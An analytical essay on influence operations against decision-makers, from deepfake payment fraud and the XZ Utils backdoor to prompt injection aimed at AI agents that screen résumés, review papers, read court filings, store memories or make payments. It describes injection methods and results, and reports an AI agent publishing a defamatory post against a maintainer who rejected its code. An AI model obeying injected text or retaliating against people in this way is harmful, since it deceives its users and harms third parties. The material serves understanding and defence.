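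Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a person's face and voice. The fraudsters had made the deepfakes from public recordings of the real people, according to a police account reported by Business Insider India. The false CFO asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee sent HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, and discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) wrote.

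Arup later said, presumably to reassure its clients, that "none of our internal systems were compromised". That is also why ordinary security measures didn't help. The employee had authority to make payments, and the banks carried out instructions from a genuine customer. A call to the real CFO before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud, since asking headquarters later exposed it.

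When this fraud is carried out by e-mail, it is called business e-mail compromise. Someone poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment, or for future payments to go to a new account. The FBI puts reported losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. That is about 15% of the $20.877 billion total for all internet crime reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, accounted for only $32.3 million according to CyberScoop, although that figure probably leaves out most of the cost of interrupted business.

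Not all of the $3 billion came from pure attacks on decisions. Some of these criminals first break into a real mailbox, and the total doesn't separate cases where the break-in was essential from cases where the clerk would have paid anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports the FBI's first figures for fraud that used AI as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million. These figures are also uncertain, because victims can't always tell whether AI was involved.

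The best evidence that attacks change decisions comes from payment fraud. Each payment leaves a record of the amount, the date and the person who approved it, and it is usually obvious that the company would not have sent money to a criminal without being deceived.

### Five complaints from one author

The Arup employee thought he was dealing with several colleagues. One suspicious executive might be an impostor, but when several familiar people attend the same meeting, each seems to confirm that the others are real. Many influence operations depend on this appearance of independent agreement, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong it is as evidence.

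Suppose a buyer is considering a new supplier. From experience, she thinks the odds are 1 to 20 that it is fraudulent, which is a probability of about 5%. She then finds five complaints about it online. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that a complaint is three times as probable if the supplier is fraudulent as it is if the supplier is honest. To update her odds, she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If the five complaints are independent, she multiplies by 3 five times:

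(1/20) × 3⁵ = 243/20 = 12.15.

Odds of 12.15 to 1 are a probability of 12.15/13.15, or about 92%. But if one customer wrote all five under different names, the last four give her no new information, and she should multiply by 3 only once. The odds are then 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%.

| Who wrote the complaints | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate customers | 243 | 92% |
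| One customer using five names | 3 | 13% |
| A rival who would have complained whatever the supplier was like | 1 | 5% |

The website stored each complaint as its author wrote it and showed it to anyone who asked, and nobody altered a message in transit. If the one customer did receive a late delivery, every complaint could be accurate. Together, though, the complaints give the false impression that five people had the same experience. No single message creates that impression, so the buyer can't find the problem by checking the messages one at a time.

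She can protect herself a little by allowing for the possibility of a single author. Say these five are the only reviews the supplier has ever had, and that 30% of a fraudulent supplier's reviewers complain, against 10% of an honest one's. Five separate complaints about an honest supplier would then be a coincidence of one in 100,000, while a single unhappy customer with five accounts is far less surprising. Suppose she gives a 1% chance, whether or not the supplier is honest, that one person wrote all the reviews. The probability of seeing five complaints is then

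0.99 × 0.3⁵ + 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0054 if the supplier is fraudulent, and

0.99 × 0.1⁵ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0010 if it is honest.

The combined likelihood ratio falls from 243 to about 5.4, and the probability of fraud from 92% to about 21%. A very small suspicion therefore makes the complaints much weaker evidence of fraud. A fraudulent supplier with five real victims can exploit this by trying to persuade buyers that one troll wrote all five complaints.

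### Investors and depositors

Hoaxes like the one against Emulex continued after 2000. In November 2016, a forged press release said that Vinci, a French construction company, had found accounting irregularities and dismissed its finance chief. Bloomberg published headlines based on it, as it had with the Emulex release, and Vinci's shares briefly fell by about 18%. France's markets regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019. As with payment fraud, the effect is fairly easy to see, because the price moved within minutes of headlines based only on the forged release.

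It can be hard to tell whether a rumor about a bank is an attack. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank, a British lender, was about to fail and urged customers to empty their accounts and safe-deposit boxes. Queues formed at some London branches. The bank said the rumor was false, and it raised £375 million from investors within a week. But it had admitted a serious error in its accounts that January, so its customers had some reason to worry. Nobody has publicly identified an author who set out to cause a run, so it may have been only a rumor that frightened people passed on.

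Bank rumors are also unusual in that they can be self-fulfilling. A bank that owes its depositors £100 million and has £15 million in cash and £90 million in sound loans can eventually pay everyone, with £5 million to spare. But if it has to sell loans quickly and gets only 80% of their value, it loses 25p for every pound it raises. If depositors withdraw £35 million, they use up the cash and force the bank to raise another £20 million, which costs it the spare £5 million. Any further withdrawal leaves it unable to repay the remaining depositors in full.

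If a false rumor leads some depositors to withdraw their money from a sound bank, the withdrawals can put it in real danger, so those who see the queue and join it may be judging correctly. An attacker therefore has to deceive only some of the depositors. Deposit insurance weakens the attack by giving most people less reason to run, although they may still worry about how long they would wait for their money.

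### Customers and regulators

In August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel replaced its logo of a seated "old timer" with a plainer one, and thousands of hostile posts followed. Cyabra, a company that analyzes online accounts, found in *Cracker Barrel Backlash Amplified by Fake Profiles* that many came from fake accounts, which used hashtags such as #BoycottCrackerBarrel and #CrackerBarrelHasFallen. It estimated that the fake accounts' content had more than 4,452,000 potential views. Potential views count how many times people could have seen the content, so the number who actually read it was probably much lower.

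The analytics company PeakMetrics and consultants hired by Cracker Barrel also studied the backlash. Carter (2025) reported PeakMetrics' figures in *The Scoop*, and investingLive (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal account of the consultants' findings.

| Analysts | What they counted | Share they considered fake |
|---|---|---|
| Cyabra | Profiles in the conversation | 21% |
| PeakMetrics | Posts on X about the logo in the first 24 hours | 44.5%, including possible bots |
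| PeakMetrics | Those calling for a boycott | 49% |
| Cracker Barrel's consultants | Online activity criticizing the company | 32% to 37% |

The estimates are compatible, because fake accounts may post more often than real ones and PeakMetrics included doubtful cases. But Carter's summary that "about half" of the outcry was fake relies on the upper end of the evidence and counts possible bots as certain ones.

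*Cracker Barrel, under fire from Donald Trump Jr. and Steak n’ Shake* (Durbin, 2025) reported on 26 August that the company had apologized but was keeping its new logo. The company later reversed that decision and withdrew the logo, along with a plan to remodel its restaurants. Its share price also fell by about 10.5% within a few days, which Cyabra says happened "in parallel" with the fake activity.

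It is much less certain that the fake accounts caused the reversal. The president's son and a rival restaurant chain were criticizing the company under their own names, and even by the highest estimate of fake activity, about half of the posts were genuine. Cyabra, as quoted by investingLive, says that bots start a story that then shapes what real people think. That's plausible, but nobody measured what the real critics would have done without the bots. Most customers may also have disliked the new logo, in which case dropping it was the right choice and the fake accounts had exaggerated a true message. In a separate study of boycotts of American retailers, Cyabra found that 12.6% of the profiles involved were inauthentic but said that the boycott itself was real.

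The best-known earlier campaign against a named company targeted Lynas, an Australian producer of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need and whose supply China dominates. Lynas was planning a processing plant in Texas and had a $120 million contract with the US Defense Department. Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, had been following DRAGONBRIDGE, its name for a network of thousands of fake accounts that promoted Chinese political interests. Some of these accounts began attacking Lynas in 2022, according to the text of Mandiant's report on HSToday.

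Some of the accounts posed as Texans. They called for protests and claimed the plant would expose residents to radiation, causing cancer and deformities in newborns, according to The Washington Times (2022). They also posted photographs of real demonstrations against Lynas in Malaysia, where its radioactive waste had caused controversy. Similar posts soon attacked two other companies, Appia and USA Rare Earth. A researcher at an Australian policy institute, quoted by fDi Intelligence, said it was the first time a network backed by the Chinese Communist Party had targeted a commercial entity for strategic purposes.

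The campaign seems to have failed. It did not produce the protests it called for, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining*, and Mandiant thought that "poor execution" had kept it from attracting much engagement. Many of its accounts were created at about the same time and had English-looking names followed by random characters. Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022) reported that Lynas and Appia told Reuters they had heard of the campaign from Mandiant. Since its targets hadn't noticed it themselves, the campaign is unlikely to have put much pressure on anyone.

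Regulators who invite public comments are more exposed to campaigns in which one source poses as many independent people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million in favor of keeping the rules, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million against them, many using real people's names without their consent. The commission repealed the rules, but its chairman had announced that plan before the comment period opened, so the comments may not have affected the decision.

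Influence operations can also target a company's government customers. After fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, misleading pictures circulated of French-made Rafale fighter jets that Pakistan had supposedly shot down. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, blamed a Chinese campaign to hurt Rafale sales. Its annual report said Chinese embassy officials had persuaded Indonesia to pause a purchase of the jets, according to Northeast Herald's *US report says China masterminded 'disinformation campaign' on Rafale after Operation Sindoor*.

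That would have been an unusually clear case of a changed decision, but the claim was wrong. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that the officials reportedly tried to stop the purchase but failed. The commission also corrected what it had said about French intelligence and about which Chinese aircraft the campaign was meant to promote. It still held that China had spread mislabeled photographs and false combat footage.

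### Volunteers who control shared software

Much of the software that companies rely on is open source, so anyone may read it and propose changes. A maintainer decides which changes to accept. Many maintainers are unpaid, and an attacker who wins one over can reach every organization that uses the program.

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, came to share control with a stranger. In October 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless improvement, followed by others. In April 2022, a Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's changes was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four. On 19 May, a Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version.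 Collin apologized for being slow and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

The complaints then became harsher. Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer" and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

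In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in test files. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in. The next month, an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. Messages from other addresses with no history elsewhere supported the request, and Debian agreed within two days. The day after that, an engineer named Andres Freund discovered the backdoor, which had reached mostly test and development versions of Linux.

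Nobody has proved who was behind these names. The security journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the e-mail addresses had never appeared anywhere else, even in data breaches, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to put pressure on Collin. Securelist, published by the security company Kaspersky, also treats Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens as parts of one effort. If so, Collin was in the same position as the buyer with five complaints, because the messages that seemed to come from two dissatisfied users and one helpful volunteer were no evidence of what his users wanted.

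Cox says that the pressure worked. It probably helped, although Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan after only one complaint from Kumar and a question from Ens. Collin was overworked and Jia Tan had been doing useful work, so he might eventually have shared control without the complaints. Still, outside payment fraud and market hoaxes, this is the best-documented case here of a target making the decision the attacker wanted, because the messages and Collin's replies are public and dated.

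The operation had two steps. The first, getting control, was an attack on a decision, because Collin had the authority to choose a co-maintainer and nobody broke into anything to influence him. The second, adding the backdoor, was sabotage of the code, which US law would presumably call an improper modification. But a check on who made the change would have found an authorized maintainer.

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands any new code. According to Willison (2026), the agent had also picked a task labeled "good first issue," which maintainers generally leave for newcomers to learn on.

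The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post combined research into his past work with invented details. He calls it an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

The operation may not have been autonomous. Shambaugh obtained the agent's activity record and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a long break, publishing the attack eight hours in. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had told it to fix bugs in scientific software and to answer comments without consulting them, but had not ordered the attack or read it in advance. The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described it as a "scientific programming God". Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the post without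 direction at 75%, the chance that its operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that there was no agent at 5%. These are his own estimates, and they rest partly on the operator's anonymous account.

The post did not get the code accepted. Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his first account but thought it would work today against the right person. He later noted that he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had time to publish a reply the same day. Someone with less experience might have given in.

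The post was also a poor example of an attack on a decision, because Shambaugh knew who had written it and why. It pressured him openly, while the messages to Collin depended on disguise. The post could do more to mislead people who read it later. Shambaugh wondered what would happen if a future employer asked a chatbot about him and it found the post and treated it as true.

### Deception in the service of a break-in

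Some attacks involve much deception but are still ordinary intrusions. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest exchange. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which hold customers' cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the employee's computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.

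In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a sham recruitment process that included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive of a fake company. The engineer then downloaded what seemed to be code for the job, which infected their computer. On 20 October, the attacker used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, the attacker used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. The first 233 million units of one currency left five wallets in four minutes, and unauthorized transfers continued for nearly four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies responsibility.

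The interview was as elaborate as the Arup video call, but the hackers used it to get malicious software onto the engineer's computer, not to persuade someone to send money. The engineer, who believed the job was real, had no say over the wallets, and nobody at Binance decided to send the money. The harm came from unauthorized access. The AI tool's role is less certain. If it accepted instructions because they came from an employee's computer, the attacker had stolen an identity, but if someone worded a request so that the tool misjudged it, that step was closer to an attack on a decision.

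The distinction affects estimates of how much harm influence operations do. The Binance theft was about twice as large as all the business e-mail compromise reported to the FBI in 2025, so counting it as influence would make influence look far more costly. It would also suggest training people to judge claims better, although limiting what one infected computer can reach might have done more.

### How often decisions change

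Skeptics think that most public influence campaigns fail, and good evidence supports them. Google said that most of the DRAGONBRIDGE channels it removed from YouTube in 2022 had no subscribers. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter before the 2016 US election and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the accounts' posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Persuasive chatbots have changed people's choices in experiments, but people rarely give a stranger's post as much attention as they give a chatbot in an experiment.

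The usual reply is that influencing one decision can be enough. A fraudster can succeed by deceiving one employee, whereas swinging an election requires influencing thousands of voters. A group that attempted frauds the size of Arup's and failed 499 times out of 500 would still steal an average of about $51,000 per attempt. View counts also don't measure this kind of success. Cox's timeline lists only seven messages from Kumar and Ens, all on a specialist mailing list, so the pressure on Collin was negligible by any measure of reach.

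This reply is convincing for decisions that one person can make alone and that are hard to undo. It is weaker for decisions such as a factory permit or a purchase of fighter jets, which take months and involve many people. It can also become an excuse for having no evidence, because almost any campaign might have influenced someone. Anyone who claims that a campaign succeeded should be able to name the decision and give some reason to think it would have gone differently without the campaign. In the Cracker Barrel case, the decision is known, but such a reason is missing.

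However, the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the effects are rare. Failed attempts often go unreported, which makes attackers look more successful than they are, but successful ones can also stay hidden. A company that gave in to fake customers may never find out, and has little reason to announce it if it does. People went back to read Collin's old e-mails only because Freund had found a backdoor. If Jia Tan had only wanted to steer the project in a direction that suited an employer, the messages would probably still look like complaints from impatient users.

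## Prompt injection aimed at an AI agent's judgment

Many organizations now have an AI agent score, rank or summarize incoming material before a person reads it, so an attacker can write for the agent instead of a person. Researchers have tested how well this works on models that screen job applicants, review scientific papers, answer questions and spend money. The results vary widely with the model and the wording.

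### Orders, dictated verdicts and persuasion

An attacker who can get an agent to read their text can order it to do something the user never asked for, such as forwarding the user's mail. They can also dictate the verdict on a task the user did assign, as when a job candidate's CV contains a hidden order to approve them. Or they can give no order and try to sway the verdict with praise or false evidence.

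| What the attacker does | Example on a printer's product page | Must the agent mistake data for a command? | Does the agent step outside its task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a new action | An order to send the seller the user's contact list | Yes | Yes |
| Dictates the verdict | An order to recommend printer A | Yes | No |
| Sways the verdict | An invented laboratory test that printer A won | No | No |

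If a prompt injection makes an agent send out a contact list, the agent takes an action its user did not authorize, and software that checks its actions might stop it. An injection that dictates or sways the agent's verdict is an attack on its judgment. This is harder to catch because the user asked for a recommendation, and a wrong one looks much like a right one.

Attackers could still sway verdicts even if engineers found a way to make models separate their instructions from the text they work on, as databases already do. A shop's database can treat every customer review strictly as data and still report a high average rating for a product whose seller submitted 500 false five-star reviews. Similarly, an agent that never obeyed instructions on a product page would still choose badly if it gave too much weight to an invented test described there, because it can believe a false claim without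 treating it as an instruction.

One sentence can be both an order and an attempt to persuade. An order to rank a candidate first also suggests that someone thinks highly of her, so if the model complies, it may be hard to tell whether it followed the order or treated the sentence as evidence of her merit.

### Ranking job applicants

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested an order and plain praise separately. They gave a model a real advertisement for an IT support job that asked for at least five years' experience, and had it rank ten invented résumés from best to worst. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the other, half had five years and half had ten.

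The researchers then added a sentence to one résumé and compared its rank with and without the addition, over 100 rounds with the résumés in random order. They tested two versions of the sentence. The "descriptive" version praised the candidate in general terms, and the "instructive" version told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. Neither added a qualification. The table gives the average number of places gained and, in brackets, how often the candidate moved up.

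| Candidate with the added sentence | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| One of ten equals | Order | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Less experienced, in the mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| Less experienced, in the mixed pool | Order | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |
| More experienced, in the mixed pool | Praise | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
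| More experienced, in the mixed pool | Order | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |

The average rank of ten candidates is 5.5, so the most that a sentence could gain them on average is 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to that with nothing but praise, which is good evidence that a model's judgment can fail without any order to obey. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the order. (Its figures for praise among equals are odd. To gain 0.6 places on average by moving up in only 7% of rounds, a candidate would have to jump more than eight places each time.)

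The candidates in the pool of equals were equally good, so the change in ranking hurt the other nine candidates but not the employer. The model's choice did not contradict the facts, but the model still lacked judgment integrity because an irrelevant sentence changed its answer.

The mixed pool is more worrying for employers. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on average when her résumé contained the injected instruction. She had only four equals to overtake, so she must typically have passed at least two or three people with twice her experience. Baxi and colleagues say weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems to understate the effect on this model.

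The benefit shrank as more candidates added the same sentence. Among equals, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten had done so. Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening becomes more resilient when manipulation is common, but part of the decline is arithmetic. Imagine a completely gullible model that always ranks the k résumés with the sentence above all the others. Their average rank is (k + 1)/2, so each of them gains

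5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2 places.

In this imaginary model, each cheat gains less as more candidates cheat. A single cheat gains 4.5 places, each of five gains 2.5, and each of eight gains only 1. Each honest candidate loses k/2 places, where k is the number of cheats, so eight cheats would push the other two candidates down by four places each. The real success rates fell faster than they would in the imaginary model, perhaps because DeepSeek-V3.2 discounted a sentence that nearly every résumé contained. The experiment didn't measure what happened to the honest candidates.

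These numbers are a poor guide to current products because the study covers one job and its models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2024 and 2025. The invented résumés differed only in experience, while real ones differ in many more ways that can affect a model's choice. Those differences could make an added sentence matter less, or give a dishonest applicant more to exaggerate.

### Reviewing scientific papers

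Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. They then hid an instruction in the papers to write a positive review with no criticism, using wording that real authors had reportedly used. The mean rating rose from 6.86 to 7.21 on a ten-point scale. The instruction worked slightly better on the first or last page than in the middle, and repeating it up to nine times made almost no difference.

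This effect is small compared with the model's ordinary errors. Without hidden text, GPT-5-mini rated the papers 1.16 points higher on average than human reviewers had. The reviewer's request also mattered more than the hidden instruction. At one of the conferences, half the papers received an 8 under the standard request, but only 7% did when the researchers told the model to be especially tough.

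Narrower orders had a larger effect than the general one. GPT-5-mini never gave a 10 in the normal reviews or under the general order, but it gave a 10 to 30% of papers containing an order to award full marks. An order to mention only one weakness also worked 30% of the time. The older GPT-4o-mini followed these two orders in 57% and 81% of cases, respectively.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found a far larger effect on the same model, GPT-5-mini. Of 1,000 papers, the model recommended accepting 54% when they were unaltered, 100% when a favorable passage was added at the start, and none when the passage was unfavorable. Some open models were barely affected, but they often gave ratings that weren't on the scale, so they may have been bad at following instructions in general.

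Several differences between the two studies probably explain the gap. Keuper put the passage directly before the paper, where the model could easily take it for part of the reviewer's request. Keuper also asked explicitly for high scores, whereas Zhu and colleagues, in their general order, asked only for a positive review. Zhu and colleagues had also told the model to be critical and given it a sample paper for each rating to compare against.

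The studies also measured different things. Both used papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference where a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it. If half the papers have a 5 and half have a 6, raising every 5 to a 6 adds only 0.5 to the mean rating but doubles the acceptance rate to 100%. In Zhu and colleagues' main setup, the model already gave 82% of the papers a 6 or an 8, so few remained that could be raised above the threshold.

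Keuper's passage combined praise with an order, so the result doesn't show which one worked. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report in *ChatGPT* that Wang and colleagues found that changes in framing and in how confident a paper sounded could shift an AI reviewer's scores, which is closer to pure persuasion. Gharami and colleagues also ran their own test on 20 papers, using ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini. Most of the doctored papers got a weak recommendation to accept, but they published no ratings for the clean versions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

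Authors have tried this on real reviewers. Keuper cites an analysis by Lin that found hidden instructions in many manuscripts but did not test whether they worked. Showing that one changed a decision would be difficult, because most conferences forbid reviewers to delegate their reviews to a chatbot, and those who do it anyway are unlikely to admit it.

### Fabricated evidence

In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to change the views that chatbots express. They distinguish their attack from prompt injection because it aims to make a model accept a claim rather than obey a command. One model first rewrites a misleading claim to seem based on research, with invented statistics and case studies. The attacker then adds this text to the chatbot's input, along with instructions to adopt the claim when answering related questions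 and to answer everything else normally.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it supported the claim. For direct questions about false brand claims, the attack raised the average score of GPT-4o's own answers from 2.6 to 9.0. It also worked on questions that didn't mention the claim. In one example, a user asked how to choose between a man and a woman for a job managing crises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read invented research about women being timid. It repeated that research and leaned toward the man, although the woman had handled three major turnarounds.

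Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5.4 strongly supported the claim, with a score of at least 8, in 23 or 27 of 33 tests, depending on which model had written the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 22 or 28, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32 with either set of evidence. All three were available by June 2026, when the study appeared, and their developers have since released stronger models. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to check a sample of GPT-4o's manipulated answers, it flagged 93% as unsafe, so it could evidently recognize such material even though it didn't do so reliably when answering.

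The added instructions ordered the model to take the claim's side, so persuasion was not the only influence. In the main tests, the researchers also attached these instructions to the user's own question, which gave the model some reason to treat them as the user's wishes. A stranger's web page would not normally have that advantage. The evidence worked less well when the researchers supplied it as plain background, and the models tended to treat it as something to quote. That is safer for users, who can discount a claim more easily if they know where it came from.

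The invented research mattered most for sensitive subjects. In a comparison that kept the instructions but replaced the research with a short supporting sentence, the score fell from 9.0 to 8.2 for brand claims and from 7.8 to 2.3 for claims about gender. Developers train their models to resist prejudice but presumably have less reason to train them to resist praise for a brand, so an attacker promoting a product may need less elaborate false evidence than one spreading prejudice.

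### Agents that can spend money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company Zscaler had found two sets of websites with hidden text for AI agents. In both cases, the attackers had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the sites. They put the text off-screen or in metadata, the part of a page that programs read but visitors don't see.

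One site posed as documentation for a Python library. It told agents working on code that they needed a $3 license key to fix an error, and explained how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The key was worthless and the money went to the attacker. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

These payments happened in Zscaler's test environment, so they show what the page could do but not that it took anyone's money. Whether the page attacked the agent's decision depends on what the agent was allowed to do. If its user had asked only for working code, paying was an unauthorized action. If the user had also given it a small budget for software, the agent was allowed to buy a license but wrongly believed it needed one. A human programmer could make the same mistake, and the site tried to cheat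 human visitors too. A spending limit might not help much, since few people would set it below $3, and ten thousand such payments would bring in $30,000.

The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. Its hidden text told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. The attackers wanted to influence the agent's judgment of the site, which didn't require the agent to do anything outside its task. In Zscaler's test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly judged the site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The fake site fooled none of the models when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

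That result resembles the clerk's telephone call to a number on file, because the models could judge the false site well enough once they could check it against something outside it. The result is less encouraging for product comparisons, where the misleading page is the seller's own and there may be no genuine page to compare it with.

### Hidden text in court filings

Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion on 24 July 2026 containing tiny white text on a white background. The text contained instructions for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to work toward overturning a clerk's decision against him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space in the document. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., said the court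 did not use AI to process filings.

No decision changed, because there was no AI system to read the text. Had there been one, the text would have been almost entirely an attempt to dictate its verdict, because Elliott was entitled to file motions and a system that summarized his motion too favorably would still have been doing its assigned task.

Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. He argued that the text could do no harm, since either no such system existed or the text would reveal that one did. But if an AI system had followed the text and the judge had relied on its summary, the defendant could have lost a ruling because of an argument it never saw. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that his later filings contained more hidden text, including a message saying he hoped nobody could see it, which fits poorly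 with his claim to have been auditing.

Spader took away Elliott's right to file documents electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first such sanction in a US court. The judge wrote that the integrity of a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". This meaning of "integrity" is useful here because the motion lacked it even though nobody altered the document after Elliott filed it. A false argument made openly would still meet this standard, because the other side could answer it.

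Brazilian courts have seen several similar cases. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) describes hidden text in documents from São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba. Tom's Hardware reported in *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* that in one case the hidden text was a request for superficial legal scrutiny, and that the court's own AI system flagged it. The lawyers were fined 84,000 reais (about $16,000), and a US court has since cited the case, according to *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (Sofia, 2026).

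The first case at Brazil's Supreme Court followed in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reported that two justices had voted to fine a lawyer who admitted hiding the text and blamed "anguish". One of the justices, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI to prepare his votes.

None of these incidents is known to have changed a ruling, but others may have gone undetected. Hidden text stays in the file, so a court that has used AI summaries could search its old filings for it and review any decision that might have depended on a summary of an affected filing.

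### False facts in an agent's memory

Injected text can also affect an agent's decisions in later tasks, because many assistants save facts for future use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. A hidden paragraph names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings and adds that it should always be recommended. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is canceled, and the assistant sends her to that company.

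Forcepoint made up this traveler, so no real decision changed. The attack would combine a false fact with an order, targeting first the assistant's advice and then the user's choice. It could work without any unauthorized action, because the assistant is supposed to give travel advice and the user is free to call anyone she likes.

The delay makes the false fact harder to judge. When the assistant reads the page, it can see that the claim comes from an unfamiliar web address. By the time the user asks for help, the claim may be one of many saved notes, alongside things she said herself. If the assistant doesn't record where each note came from, it can't give less weight to the one from the unfamiliar site.

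It's also debatable whether the stored data remain as the security policy requires. The assistant wrote the false note itself, using permission its developer had given it, so a log of who changed the memory would look normal. Someone could still call the change improper because an outsider chose the content. The attack meets the condition on stored data if the policy lets the assistant save what it reads on strangers' pages, but is closer to tampering if the policy forbids this.

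Researchers have tested a related attack called MINJA, in which the attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory and only sends the agent ordinary-looking requests. According to TechRadar, more than 95% of attempts to plant a false record succeeded, and more than 70% of attacks achieved their aim. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all old models now. The test conditions were also idealized, according to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, so the rates for real products could be much lower. However, TechRadar reports that the weakness has also been demonstrated in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

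### Agents compared with people

People and models can both put too much trust in statistics and official-sounding phrases. The fabricated evidence misled chatbots this way, and forged press releases have misled investors. Zhu and colleagues compare their finding about the first and last pages to the way human readers pay most attention to the beginning and end of a document. But none of these experiments gave the same doctored material to people, so they don't show whether a recruiter or referee would have done better.

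Hidden text can mislead an AI agent but not a person, who can't see it. A person can't report it either, whereas the Brazilian court's system did. Some programs miss hidden text for the same reason people do. Keuper found that tools that read a page as an image missed the white text, while those that extracted the text from the file passed it on to the model.

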